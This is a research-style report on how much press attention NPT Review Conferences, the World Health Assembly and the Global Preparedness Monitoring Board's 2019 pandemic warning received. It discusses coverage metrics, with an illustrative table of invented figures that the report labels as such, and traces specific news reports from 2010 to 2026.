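# Nuclear and Pandemic Review Meetings That Drew Little Public Attention

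## The meetings, the reports and how attention to them is measured

Governments review some of the gravest dangers to human life on a fixed schedule. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) meet about every five years to assess how states are carrying it out. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet every May at the World Health Assembly. Since 2019 a small panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), has also published reports on how ready the world is for a health emergency. The board warned of a respiratory pandemic in its first report, a few months before COVID-19. These are all scheduled events, meaning meetings or reports whose dates are set in advance, unlike accidents, outbreaks or attacks. They receive little public attention relative to the size of the dangers they address.

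### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its Review Conferences

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 states parties. It rests on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the nuclear-weapon states commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament, and Article IV protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The two sides have long disagreed about who is keeping their part. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told reporters in May 2026 that nuclear-armed states are wrong to assume that others will keep their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons while they neglect their own commitment to disarm.

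The treaty provides for a review every five years but gives almost no guidance on how to run one. Much of the procedure is custom, which Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova describes in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's explainer *NPT Review Process* (2023). In each of the three years before the conference, a Preparatory Committee meets for two weeks, in Vienna, Geneva and New York in turn. Ideally these sessions would produce draft rules, an agenda, a summary of the discussion and recommendations. But before the last round, Arms Control Today's *States-Parties Prepare for NPT Review Conference* noted that no session since 2002 had adopted its chair's factual summary by consensus. Chairs usually issue the summary on their own authority instead.

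The last session also sets the conference dates. According to the United Nations record, the committee chose in spring 2025 to hold the conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. When that session closed on 9 May 2025, Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball already saw little room for optimism about an agreed text (*Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, 2025). An editor could therefore have known a year ahead when the conference would end, and predicted with fair confidence that it would end without agreement.

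The Review Conference lasts four weeks. It opens with three to five days of general debate, in which foreign ministers and other heads of delegation read out their governments' positions. Three Main Committees start work towards the end of the first week, one on disarmament and security assurances, one on non-proliferation and regional issues, and one on peaceful uses and everything else. Smaller subsidiary bodies take up issues that need closer discussion, such as a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The committee chairs circulate draft reports, which delegations negotiate with the aim of giving the conference president agreed texts by the end of the third week.

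No Main Committee has adopted a substantive report since 2000, Mukhatzhanova writes, partly because states close to agreement on one part of the bargain hold back while other parts remain in dispute. The chairs pass their unagreed drafts upward, and the president spends the final week assembling an outcome document, the text the conference tries to agree on at its close. Several presidents have invited 15 to 25 influential states into a separate room to bargain over it, which annoyed the states left out. The president then submits the final version to the full conference on the last day.

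In practice, the conferences adopt their outcome documents by consensus, which means that no state objects, so a single government can block one. The draft rules of procedure for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), call for every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance but allow a vote if those efforts fail. The president must first wait 48 hours and try again to reach agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the states taking part. If all 191 parties attended and voted, 128 votes would be enough to adopt the text.

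Consensus has also meant different things at different times. In *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Nick Arndt counts only one conference, in 2000, at which states agreed without caveats on both a review of the past five years and a plan for the future. States reached their other agreements by attaching reservations to the record, writing the disagreement into the document, or adopting the plan and leaving the review to the president. Arndt concludes that a fully negotiated text should count as the exception. Governments and commentators still mostly judge a conference by whether it produces one. *The False Binary* (2026), from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, observes that much of the attention before the 2026 conference went to whether it would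 produce a consensus document and avoid becoming the third "failed" conference in a row.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, went through four drafts but did not put the text forward for adoption after delegations failed to agree on a paragraph about Iran. The treaty remains in force, and the next conference is due in 2031.

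### The World Health Assembly

The World Health Assembly is WHO's highest governing body. Its delegates come from every member state (194, according to Global Health NOW's *The World Health Assembly*, 2022) and speak for their governments, not as independent experts. According to WHO, the Assembly's main function is to determine the organisation's policies, including by adopting international conventions, regulations and recommendations to member states. It also appoints the Director-General for a five-year term and approves the budget.

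A 34-member Executive Board prepares the Assembly's agenda. At the Assembly, Committee A deals mainly with the programme and budget, and Committee B handles administrative, financial and legal matters. Working groups open to all member states can negotiate between sessions and report back. The meeting is short. The Pan American Health Organization's page *World Health Assembly (WHA)* lists dates spanning nine days in 2025 and six in 2026.

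The breadth of this agenda makes coverage hard to measure. A Review Conference considers one treaty and ends with states either adopting a single final document or not, whereas the Assembly passes resolutions on many unrelated subjects, including pandemic preparedness. A newspaper may report at length on the election of a Director-General or a dispute over money without mentioning pandemic risk, so the number of articles that mention the Assembly can be a poor measure of attention to that risk.

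### The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board

The GPMB grew out of the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Afterwards, the UN Secretary-General set up a Global Health Crises Task Force, which called in July 2017 for robust monitoring of the world's preparedness, according to *Public health round-up* in WHO's journal. WHO and the World Bank launched the Board in May 2018. Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, explained in UN News' *New health board aims to break ‘cycle of panic and neglect’* that governments step up their efforts when a disease threatens and forget about them once the threat has passed. The Board was meant to interrupt that habit by reporting every year, whether or not there was an outbreak.

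International agreements often rely on states to report on themselves, and Spark Street Advisors' *Independent Monitoring for the Pandemic Accord* (2023) cites evidence that such reports tend to be late, missing or of poor quality. This was another argument for having outsiders do the monitoring.

The Board first met in September 2018 under Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, and Elhadj As Sy of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The World Bank's *Global Preparedness Monitoring Board convenes for the first time in Geneva* (2018) listed the Board's tasks as monitoring progress, identifying gaps and advocating for preparedness. The Board can publish a report, brief ministers at the G20 and call on governments to spend more, but it cannot make them do so. A footnote in its strategic plan for 2021–2023, *A World Prepared*, states that the accountability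 the Board seeks rests on moral rather than formal authority.

Moral authority depends on a reputation for independence, and accounts of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's independence differ. In the Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), the members declared that they worked independently of all parties, including WHO and the World Bank. In *Securing independence in global health oversight* (2025), Schwalbe, Hannon and colleagues judged that independence to be limited. They reviewed the Board's public documents against criteria based partly on 54 interviews, and found that WHO and the Bank fund the Board and appoint its 15 members, that the Board communicates its findings through WHO, and that members must give 60 days' notice before publishing elsewhere on their oversight work. The scoring involves judgement, but the arrangements are clear, and they give WHO, whose work the Board assesses,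 partial control over the Board's publicity.

A body that can only publish can still have influence. Schwalbe and colleagues credit a similar panel, the Independent Monitoring Board for polio, with helping to persuade the World Health Assembly to declare polio eradication an emergency programme in 2012. That panel reviews one programme and can name countries that are performing badly. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) tracks 90 indicators of risk, preparedness and impact across the whole world, so its message is more diffuse and has no obvious audience. Its mandate ends in 2026. In the news release for its last report, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board asked political leaders to set up a permanent independent monitor.

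### Measuring attention

The comparison case is the yearly UN climate conference, the Conference of the Parties (COP) to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, where member states review and negotiate what they will do about global warming. Like the other meetings, it is scheduled in advance and works largely by consensus, but news coverage of climate change peaks around it.

Comparing how much attention meetings get requires deciding what to count. The usual measure is the number of articles in a fixed set of outlets that contain certain words. This count is easy to make and repeat, but it depends heavily on the words chosen. A search for "nuclear" also returns articles about power stations, while a search for "NPT" misses articles that use only "the nuclear treaty".

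A count also treats a paragraph on an inside page as equal to the lead story, so measuring prominence can give a different result. Wormald (1998) found in *Placement* that, on newspaper front pages, stories built around a contest, a conflict or an injustice made up 31% of all stories but 35% of lead stories. The gap is small, but it suggests that editors give such stories slightly more weight even after deciding to print them.

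The duration of coverage matters as well as the amount, because a hundred articles in one day leave a different impression from a hundred over a month. *Two faces of media attention*, a 2014 study of US and Belgian news, defines a "media storm" as coverage that rises suddenly, reaches a high level and stays there for a sustained period. *What Is a Media Storm?*, a UC Davis piece presenting a 2026 book on the subject, sets the minimum period at a week. A conference that gets heavy coverage on its first and last days but none in between would not qualify.

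The number of articles, their prominence and the duration of coverage all reflect what editors do. Search interest, or how often people look up a term, measures what the audience does. Public awareness, which has to be established by survey, measures what people retain. One can rise without the others. The GPMB's strategic plan says that the launches of the Board's first two reports led to numerous interviews and mentions in the media, but it also lists among the Board's problems that its reports "are not widely known despite communication efforts".

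Two ratios make coverage of different subjects comparable. The first is attention lift, which sets coverage of a subject during an event against coverage of the same subject in an ordinary period before it:

attention lift = (articles during the event ÷ days of the event) ÷ (articles in the ordinary period ÷ days of that period)

A lift of 1 means that the event made no difference to the volume of coverage, and a lift of 3 means that coverage tripled. The second ratio is share of coverage:

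share of coverage = articles on the subject ÷ all articles in the same outlets over the same days

Because some articles cover several subjects, *Point process analysis of geographical diffusion of news in Argentina* (2024) calculates each topic's share of the news so that all the shares add up to 1 each day. A subject can therefore lose share without losing any articles, because other subjects have received more coverage. The timing of events alone can cause this. In the week of 18 May 2026, the NPT conference was in its final days, the World Health Assembly opened and the GPMB launched its last report.

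The table uses only invented numbers to show how the two ratios behave for a group of newspapers that together print 1,000 articles a day.

| Subject and event (invented numbers) | Articles per day before | Articles per day during | Lift | Share before | Share during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, four-week treaty conference | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Climate change, two-week conference | 10 | 30 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
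| Pandemic preparedness, one-day report launch | 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

These newspapers ordinarily print twice as many articles about nuclear weapons as about climate change. Wars, missile tests and threats keep nuclear war in the news whether or not diplomats are meeting. The conference itself gets little attention, adding only two articles a day. Of the 616 articles on nuclear weapons printed during its four weeks, 560 would have appeared at the ordinary rate anyway.

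Lift is informative only next to the share or the plain count. In the third row, for example, a twentyfold rise amounts to two articles. Where a subject had no coverage beforehand, as the Argentine study found for some topics, lift is undefined because the divisor is zero.

Averages over a long event can also mislead. Suppose that 40 of the 56 additional nuclear articles appeared on the opening and closing days, 20 on each. Lift would be 2 on those two days and barely above 1 on the other 26. The four-week average of 1.1 would be correct, but it would not show that coverage rose noticeably on only two days.

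The hardest choice is which ordinary period to use as the baseline. Iran's delegate told the 2026 Review Conference that the United States and Israel had begun a new war on his country on 28 February, two months before the conference opened. Nuclear coverage in March and April was probably so high that, with those months as the baseline, lift could fall below 1 even if a reporter attended the conference every day. A baseline from the previous autumn would make lift too high, because articles about the war would count as attention to the conference. Neither figure is reliable without a separate count of articles that mention the conference.

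## Press coverage of nuclear treaty review conferences, 1995 to 2026

We found no systematic count of press articles about the NPT Review Conferences, though one may exist. The evidence consists of individual news reports, complaints from people who attended or followed the conferences, and one survey of writing on nuclear subjects in general. The complaints are not based on article counts, and the survey did not separate out articles about the conferences.

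### A count of nuclear editorials

In *Comparing Nuclear Threat Perceptions Among Policy Shapers and Opinion Makers*, Bergstrom (2015) surveyed coverage of nuclear issues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. She counted editorials in four US newspapers (the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post) and articles in five foreign-policy journals and magazines. Between September 2001 and September 2013, the newspapers printed 861 editorials on nuclear issues, about 18 per paper per year, and the journals and magazines printed 292 articles.

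Bergstrom adds that the same newspapers gave climate change more than twice as much coverage over the same period. The comparison leaves out the journals. She gives no number for climate change and does not say whether she counted only editorials or news reports too. If she counted only editorials, there were more than 1,722. Because the comparison covers twelve years as a whole, it cannot show whether coverage of either subject rose during a conference. Editorials are a newspaper's own opinion pieces, so a paper could have reported on a Review Conference every day in its news pages without adding to Bergstrom's total.

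In Bergstrom's breakdown by topic, Iran's nuclear programme accounted for more than a third of the journal articles and more than a third of the editorials. Proliferation in general, the treaty's own subject, was the topic of 14% of the journal articles and none of the editorials, although the period included the 2005 and 2010 Review Conferences. Some editorials may still have discussed those conferences, because Bergstrom filed anything about a particular country under that country. But the four editorial boards evidently wrote about nuclear weapons mainly in connection with particular countries and events. In the year after North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013, they published 13 editorials on its programme, while the journals published five articles.

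### Outcomes from 1995 to 2022

States extended the treaty indefinitely at the 1995 conference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*. In 2000 they agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament. Peace and Health Blog's *The NPT Review Conference* (2010) reports that ten years later they had made little progress on nearly all of them.

The 2005 conference collapsed after disagreement over the agenda held up substantive discussion for a long time. Time (2010) attributed the failure largely to a feeling among non-nuclear states that the nuclear powers, especially the United States, were not disarming as they had promised. In 2010, states agreed on what Meyer (2011), in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*, describes as the first substantive final document in a decade, with a 64-point action plan.

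No conference since then has produced one. In 2015, states could not agree on how to convene a meeting about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the proposal and blamed Egypt and other Arab states for insisting on a deadline of March 2016, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

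Review conferences often fail. Six of the ten held before 2026 ended without a binding consensus document, according to *Will the NPT Review End Successfully?* (2026), an article in PassBlue, a news site that specialises in the United Nations. It is not yet clear how widely the press reported the conferences of 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2022, but there is better evidence for 2010, 2015 and 2026.

### American newspapers and the 2010 agreement

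The 2010 conference ran from 3 to 28 May. A legal note from the American Society of International Law, *United States Pursues Nonproliferation Agenda at NPT Review Conference* (2010), cites 12 stories from the New York Times and the Washington Post, with their dates and page numbers. The only front-page story ran on 12 April, three weeks before the conference, and appears to concern President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, which opened in Washington that day. Of the other 11, seven appeared between 1 and 6 May and four between 29 and 31 May. The note cites no stories from the 22 days in between, when delegations were negotiating the text.

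The lawyers' note cites stories to support particular statements, so the two papers may well have published more. Still, the citations show that the American press did not ignore the conference. Both papers had reporters cover its opening and close, and ran their stories on inside pages.

The 2010 review conference also gave reporters plenty to write about. Diplomats told the New York Times that the last days resembled a poker game between the United States and Iran, in a story that Ploughshares' *Consensus Achieved at the NPT Review Conference* (2010) excerpted in a daily press digest. Earlier that week, Vice President Joe Biden had met Arab ambassadors at the White House to work out compromise wording on the Middle East. According to Time, the Iranian delegates were so surprised that Washington would accept a mention of Israel in the document that they asked to delay the final session so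 they could call their government. The 2,000 or so delegates applauded when agreement came.

Editors drew quite different stories from the same document. The New York Times led on 189 nations reaffirming the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The Washington Post's *At Nuclear Conference, U.S. Expects Little, Gains Little* (Sheridan, 2010) pointed out that the text named Israel but not Iran, which as a member of the treaty could block any wording it disliked. Time presented the outcome as an unexpected success, and PBS's *Countries Agree to Nuclear Weapon Free Zone in Mideast* focused on the plan for a regional conference in 2012. Middlebury's *Treaty Conference Close Sees NY Times, Washington Post Quoting CNS Experts* also lists the Washington Times, which reported Israel's objections. Middlebury was publicising its own researchers, whom all four publications it listed had quoted, but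 the list is useful evidence of who covered the close.

The Carnegie Moscow Center (2010) commented that the conference had delivered "none of the sensations that some journalists had hoped for". Attention also moved on quickly. On 31 May the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, issued a report on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. By 1 June the Ploughshares digest was listing a New York Times story on that report directly beneath the one about the treaty.

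### Complaints of silence in Britain in 2015

The complaint about 2015 comes from David Lowry, a former director of the European Proliferation Information Centre and an opponent of Britain's Trident nuclear missiles. Two days before the conference closed, he called it the most important conference of the year so far and objected that it had received "minimal media coverage" (Lowry, in *Pressing ahead with Trident, only the UK hasn't noticed*). On the last day he repeated the complaint in much the same words in the Morning Star, a left-wing British daily (Lowry, in *Nuclear powers sanctioned*), so the two articles should be counted as one source.

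Lowry's most specific charge was that British print and broadcast media did not report the warhead figures that the United States released at the start of the conference. US Secretary of State John Kerry spoke in New York on the opening day, and his government disclosed that it had 4,717 warheads in its stockpile in September 2014 and had dismantled 10,251 over the previous 20 years. Lowry does not list the outlets he checked or explain how he searched them, so his claim is an observation by someone who followed the subject closely and wanted more coverage of it.

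He blamed the general election campaign, and the dates partly support him. Britain voted on 7 May, ten days after the conference opened, so the campaign could easily have crowded out the opening speeches and the warhead figures. But it cannot explain the lack of coverage in the two weeks after the vote. By then, Lowry reports, the British media were covering a Royal Navy submariner's allegations that security around the Trident missiles was poor, so they were not avoiding nuclear weapons as a subject.

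Lowry's complaint and the American stories of 2010 do not show that coverage collapsed in five years, because they compare American newspapers in one year with British media in another. The 2010 conference also ended in agreement, whereas Lowry was writing before the outcome of the 2015 conference was known. The specialist press, at least, did report the 2015 failure. Physics Today covered it, and *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* (Kimball and Reif, 2015) reported it in Arms Control Today. Neither publication reaches a general audience, so Lowry could be right about the British mainstream media but wrong to imply that nobody was reporting.

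### The 2026 conference

Governments gave the 2026 conference less weight than earlier ones. In the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026), Emmanuelle Maitre observed that delegations were smaller and less senior than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. Elbahtimy's *The 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that of the five nuclear-weapon states, only France and Britain sent anyone of ministerial rank. Japan's prime minister had attended in 2022, but Japan sent someone more junior in 2026. Before the opening, the Arms Control Association's *Future of Nonproliferation Treaty on the Line at the 11th Review Conference* (2026) warned reporters that the US delegation would, for the first time, not be led by a Senate-confirmed ambassador with NPT experience. News reports often gave the number of participants as 191,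 the treaty's membership, but Flatoff and Kimball, reporting from New York, put the number of states present at 130.

On the first day, the United States, joined by Australia and the United Arab Emirates, objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's 34 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mainly of developing countries, had nominated Iran. Iran would probably have won a vote, so the objectors avoided one by formally dissociating themselves from the decision and letting the election proceed.

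The rest of the general debate was just as bad-tempered. Delegations that feel attacked in a speech may claim a right of reply, and Elbahtimy cites a tally of 34 such replies in the opening debate, compared with five in 2022. The United States and Iran argued over the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, Ukraine accused Russia of nuclear blackmail, and China called Japan a "nuclear threshold state", one that could build a bomb quickly. The United States also complained that it was paying 32.82% of the conference's costs while China paid 0.91%, and China replied that the United States should first pay its arrears.

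Do Hung Viet, the conference president, circulated a draft outcome document unusually early to leave more time for negotiation. He cut it from 13 pages to eight by removing whatever states could not accept. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an account of the final day, the last draft appeared at midnight without the earlier paragraphs on the Korean Peninsula and on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries. It also no longer mentioned the IAEA's principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant. One paragraph was still in brackets, the usual sign that states have not agreed. That paragraph ended by stressing that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

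Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet could have put the text to the conference, which would have forced one of the two governments to block it publicly. When the delegations reassembled at about 5 p.m., he told them he would not do so. He then asked states to adopt at least some improvements to the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked those too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

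Observers disagree about how much of the conference's failure was due to the dispute over Iran. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House agrees that the Iran conflict was the main cause but argues that another dispute might have prevented agreement anyway. It adds that the five nuclear-weapon states had already forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, leaving a final draft that asked only for "constructive dialogue". On this reading, adopting the document would have been a retreat from earlier promises, and coverage that focused only on the US–Iran dispute would have missed this.

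### Who reported the 2026 conference

International news agencies supplied much of the coverage in general news outlets. When the 2026 conference opened, the Associated Press reported the clash over Iran's vice-presidency, and local outlets such as the Atlanta television station WSB-TV carried the story (*US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program*, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also covered the dispute prominently. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language daily with an English edition, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn put the risk of a new arms race in their headlines (*‘Looming’ Risk of Nuclear Arms Race, UN Proliferation Meeting Hears*, 2026; *NPT signatories fear ‘looming’ risk of nuclear arms race*, 2026).

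The reports that can be dated to the middle weeks come from more specialised outlets. PassBlue published a long piece on 13 May about the obstacles to agreement. *Can the NPT Survive Amid Global Disorder?* (2026), a commentary in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, appeared two days later. Elbahtimy was writing for subscribers to his own newsletter. General newspapers may have carried something in those weeks, but they had little to report because the first draft was already out, the decisive bargaining was private, and the conference would not reach a decision until the last day.

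News agencies also covered the end of the conference. ABC News, Newsday and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution all ran Lederer's (2026) AP story, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*. Arab News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail* (2026) and Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) both described talks "held amid low expectations", wording that evidently came from a shared agency text. Dawn carried reports from both the start and the end of the conference.

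Viet's decision not to force a vote made the result harder to report. Associated Press' *UN conference on nuclear non-proliferation fails to reach agreement* (2026), carried by the New Zealand broadcaster 1News, reported that he had not identified who blocked consensus. This was apparently an earlier version of Lederer's story. The fuller Associated Press text in the Atlanta paper included Viet's explanation, from a later news conference, that "no one blocked consensus". The 2022 result had been easier to report because Russia alone had objected.

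The timing was also awkward. ABC's copy is timestamped 12:18 a.m. on Saturday, at the start of the Memorial Day weekend in the United States. But the timing alone would not have kept the conference out of the papers, because the 2010 conference also closed on the Friday before Memorial Day, and both the New York Times and the Washington Post had stories about it the next morning.

It is not established whether the Guardian, Reuters or those two newspapers published their own reports in 2026. The answer would considerably affect any judgement about neglect. When four outlets print one agency story, a database search returns four articles, although only one reporter did the work. A newspaper that sends its own correspondent adds one article to the count but may add much more to what readers learn. The 2026 coverage reached readers in at least four countries, but much of the traceable coverage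 came from one or two agencies.

At least one Russian newspaper continued its coverage for longer. On 4 June, almost a fortnight after the negotiations ended, the business daily Kommersant published an interview with Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, in which he blamed the outcome on political disagreements and on the actions of Israel and the United States. The headline, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (Chernenko, 2026), quotes him as saying that sharp and sometimes insoluble contradictions had emerged within the first weeks. The interview gave general readers a participant's account of the negotiations, though only from one side.

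Meyer (2026) wrote in *Requiem for a Treaty* that the conference was "hardly noticed" amid wars and geopolitical tension. That is too strong if he meant that news organisations failed to report it, since agencies ran stories at the beginning and end. It may well be true of the public, because two bursts of agency stories in a four-week meeting are easy to miss, but nobody appears to have surveyed readers. Maitre complained instead that the lack of a final document received most of the attention, even though everyone had expected that result, while a month of discussion on other subjects received much less.

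## Press coverage of pandemic warnings and health assemblies before COVID-19

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned of a pandemic in September 2019. Reuters, CNN and the Guardian all published stories about the warning within about a day, contrary to the common claim that nobody reported it.

People may call a warning neglected because news organisations never reported it, because coverage ended within days and few people remembered it, or because governments knew about it and failed to act, which can happen however much the press prints. More publicity on launch day would help only in the first case.

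### The Board's first report

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board put *A World at Risk* online on 17 September 2019, although its own website gives the date as 18 September. In the foreword, the co-chairs, Gro Harlem Brundtland and Elhadj As Sy, described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving and highly lethal respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The figures are for a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic in a world with far more air travel, where such a disease could spread around the globe in less than 36 hours.

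The foreword gives no date or probability. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board later wrote on its *About us* page that it had "predicted the immediate threat" of a major respiratory pandemic. That description is generous, because the Board had warned only that such a pandemic could happen.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board called for seven actions and set progress indicators for each, to be met by September 2020. Heads of government were to fund preparedness from national budgets and appoint a national coordinator. Groups such as the G7 and G20 were to check every year whether they had kept their earlier promises. To prepare for a respiratory pandemic, the Board wanted investment in vaccines, antiviral drugs and spare manufacturing capacity, and a system for countries to immediately share the genome sequence of any new pathogen. It asked the UN to run at least two exercises,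 one of them simulating the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory pathogen.

Some indicators were easy to check, such as US$100 million a year for the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which WHO draws on when an outbreak begins. Others were vague, such as "fewer, but better harmonized coordination mechanisms".

The press release, which the US National Academy of Medicine also published as *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics*, stressed the death toll and the speed of spread. It added that 59 countries had drawn up national action plans for health security by July 2019, but that none had fully financed its plan. The news came out five days before the Board's official launch, scheduled for 22 September in New York, and globalhealth.no's *World at Risk from Deadly Pandemics* said that the report was already available to read.

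### Three days of coverage

At least a dozen general and business outlets covered the report between 17 and 19 September. The daily press digest of the health-policy organisation KFF listed Reuters and Fast Company on 17 September and CNN on 18 September. Another KFF list included the Guardian, Fortune and The Week on 18 September, and Vox and Insider on 19 September. *World unprepared for pandemic, panel warns* (Camino Gonzalez, 2019), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and a story in The Japan Times (2019) also appeared on 18 September. The technology site Slashdot shared the Guardian's story in *Experts Warn World 'Grossly Unprepared' For Future Pandemics*.

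A digest that draws on hundreds of sources shows that stories existed, but not how prominent they were. Fortune's item, for example, opened a daily health newsletter (Mukherjee, 2019, *Experts Warn We Aren’t Prepared for a Global Health Crisis*). Some outlets also ran the same story. VOA's *World at Risk of Pandemics That Could Kill Millions, Panel Warns* is a Reuters story, and the Japan Times text shares whole sentences with it, including the misprint "a international expert panel". The number of outlets therefore overstates the amount of reporting, as it does for the nuclear conference of 2026.

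Readers of the coverage might not have learned that the Board existed. CNN attributed the warning to WHO, as did the Independent's headline for *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions* (Cockburn, 2019). *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people* (Vavra, 2019) also called it a WHO report, and said that a pandemic could kill 80 million people in less than 36 hours, whereas the Board had given 36 hours as the time the disease would take to spread.

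Deutsche Welle and Voice of America illustrated the story with pictures of Ebola workers or treatment centres, as did the development news site Devex in *New report warns of the consequences of inaction on preparedness*. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with bodily fluids, so it was a poor example of the airborne disease that the Board feared most. But there was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the time, and the Board had mentioned it in the press release.

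Coverage then faded quickly. On 20 September, Healthcare Purchasing News, a trade magazine for hospital buyers, ran *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million* (2019). On 23 September, the consultancy Itad published a blog post that quoted the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board and discussed what evaluators could contribute. This is the latest known item from that month, and there is no sign that the official launch the day before produced a second round of stories. A search of full newspaper archives might find more, but on present evidence the coverage did not last the week that the UC Davis definition of a media storm requires.

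### Why editors moved on

Ali Khan, dean of the College of Public Health at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, offered one explanation the day after the report appeared. Media stories had highlighted its main message, that the risk was growing and the world was unprepared. Khan wrote on Twitter that this was not a new revelation, according to *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*, a story from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre with its own infectious disease news service.

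Editors had good reason to agree with him. In April 2017 CNN ran a story, which KFF also listed, giving seven reasons why the risk of a pandemic was greater than ever. The same year, Time reported that global health experts, including Bill Gates and the then head of WHO, thought far too little was being done to prepare. Reuters ended its story on the Board by noting that WHO had said earlier in 2019 that another influenza pandemic was inevitable.

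Although such warnings were familiar, reporters still covered this one at first, evidently because it included an estimate of 80 million deaths and came from a panel co-chaired by a former prime minister. They needed a new development to write a second article, and the Board had given them few to expect. No government had to accept or reject its recommendations, and its deadlines were a year away.

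Khan also criticised the Board for not calling for a deputy UN secretary for health or a new preparedness fund, and for proposing no clear new actions for WHO beyond reorganisation. Michael Osterholm, who directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP's news, praised the report but wanted clearer targets for government investment and plans for problems such as a breakdown in the supply of 151 lifesaving drugs. Both men were judging the report as public health policy, but a proposal for a new post or fund would probably also have drawn more press coverage, because governments would have had to accept or reject it and some would have objected to the cost.

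### What governments did with the warning

The only known government response before the pandemic came from the G20 health ministers, who met in Okayama, Japan, a month after the report appeared. In the declaration they adopted on 20 October, the ministers "take note" of the report and mention its seven actions (G20, 2019). In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The ministers express more approval of other work in the same section, where they "commend" the achievements of WHO's emergencies programme and "welcome" progress on vaccine research.

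They also said they were concerned that the Contingency Fund for Emergencies lacked sustainable financing, and encouraged countries and donors to contribute to it or to similar schemes. They did not name a sum, although the Board had asked for $100 million a year. The specialist site Health Policy Watch reported on the declaration two days later. The excerpt KFF reprinted covers universal health coverage, ageing, drug-resistant infections and health emergencies, but does not mention the Board.

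The earliest parliamentary paper known to cite the report came from Germany's parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020) in the spring of 2020, after the pandemic had begun. The paper cites the Board's findings to support its statement that the world was badly prepared for pandemics.

Governments therefore knew about the report and did little, but they had only about three months between its publication and the first known cases of COVID-19. No government could have built vaccine factories or trained a health workforce in that time, and the Board itself had allowed a year for the first steps. *World dangerously unprepared for next pandemic* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that in September 2020 the Board found that the world had made little progress. Governments' response to earlier warnings is easier to criticize. The Board had reviewed the advice of the panels that followed the 2009 influenza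 pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, and concluded that governments and agencies had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all.

### The 2011 review of the International Health Regulations

One of those earlier panels examined the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states prepare for, detect and report outbreaks that could cross borders. The 2009 H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") pandemic was the first international emergency in which the rules were used. WHO set up the review committee in 2010 under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The committee published a draft on 10 March 2011 and sent its final report to the World Health Assembly in May.

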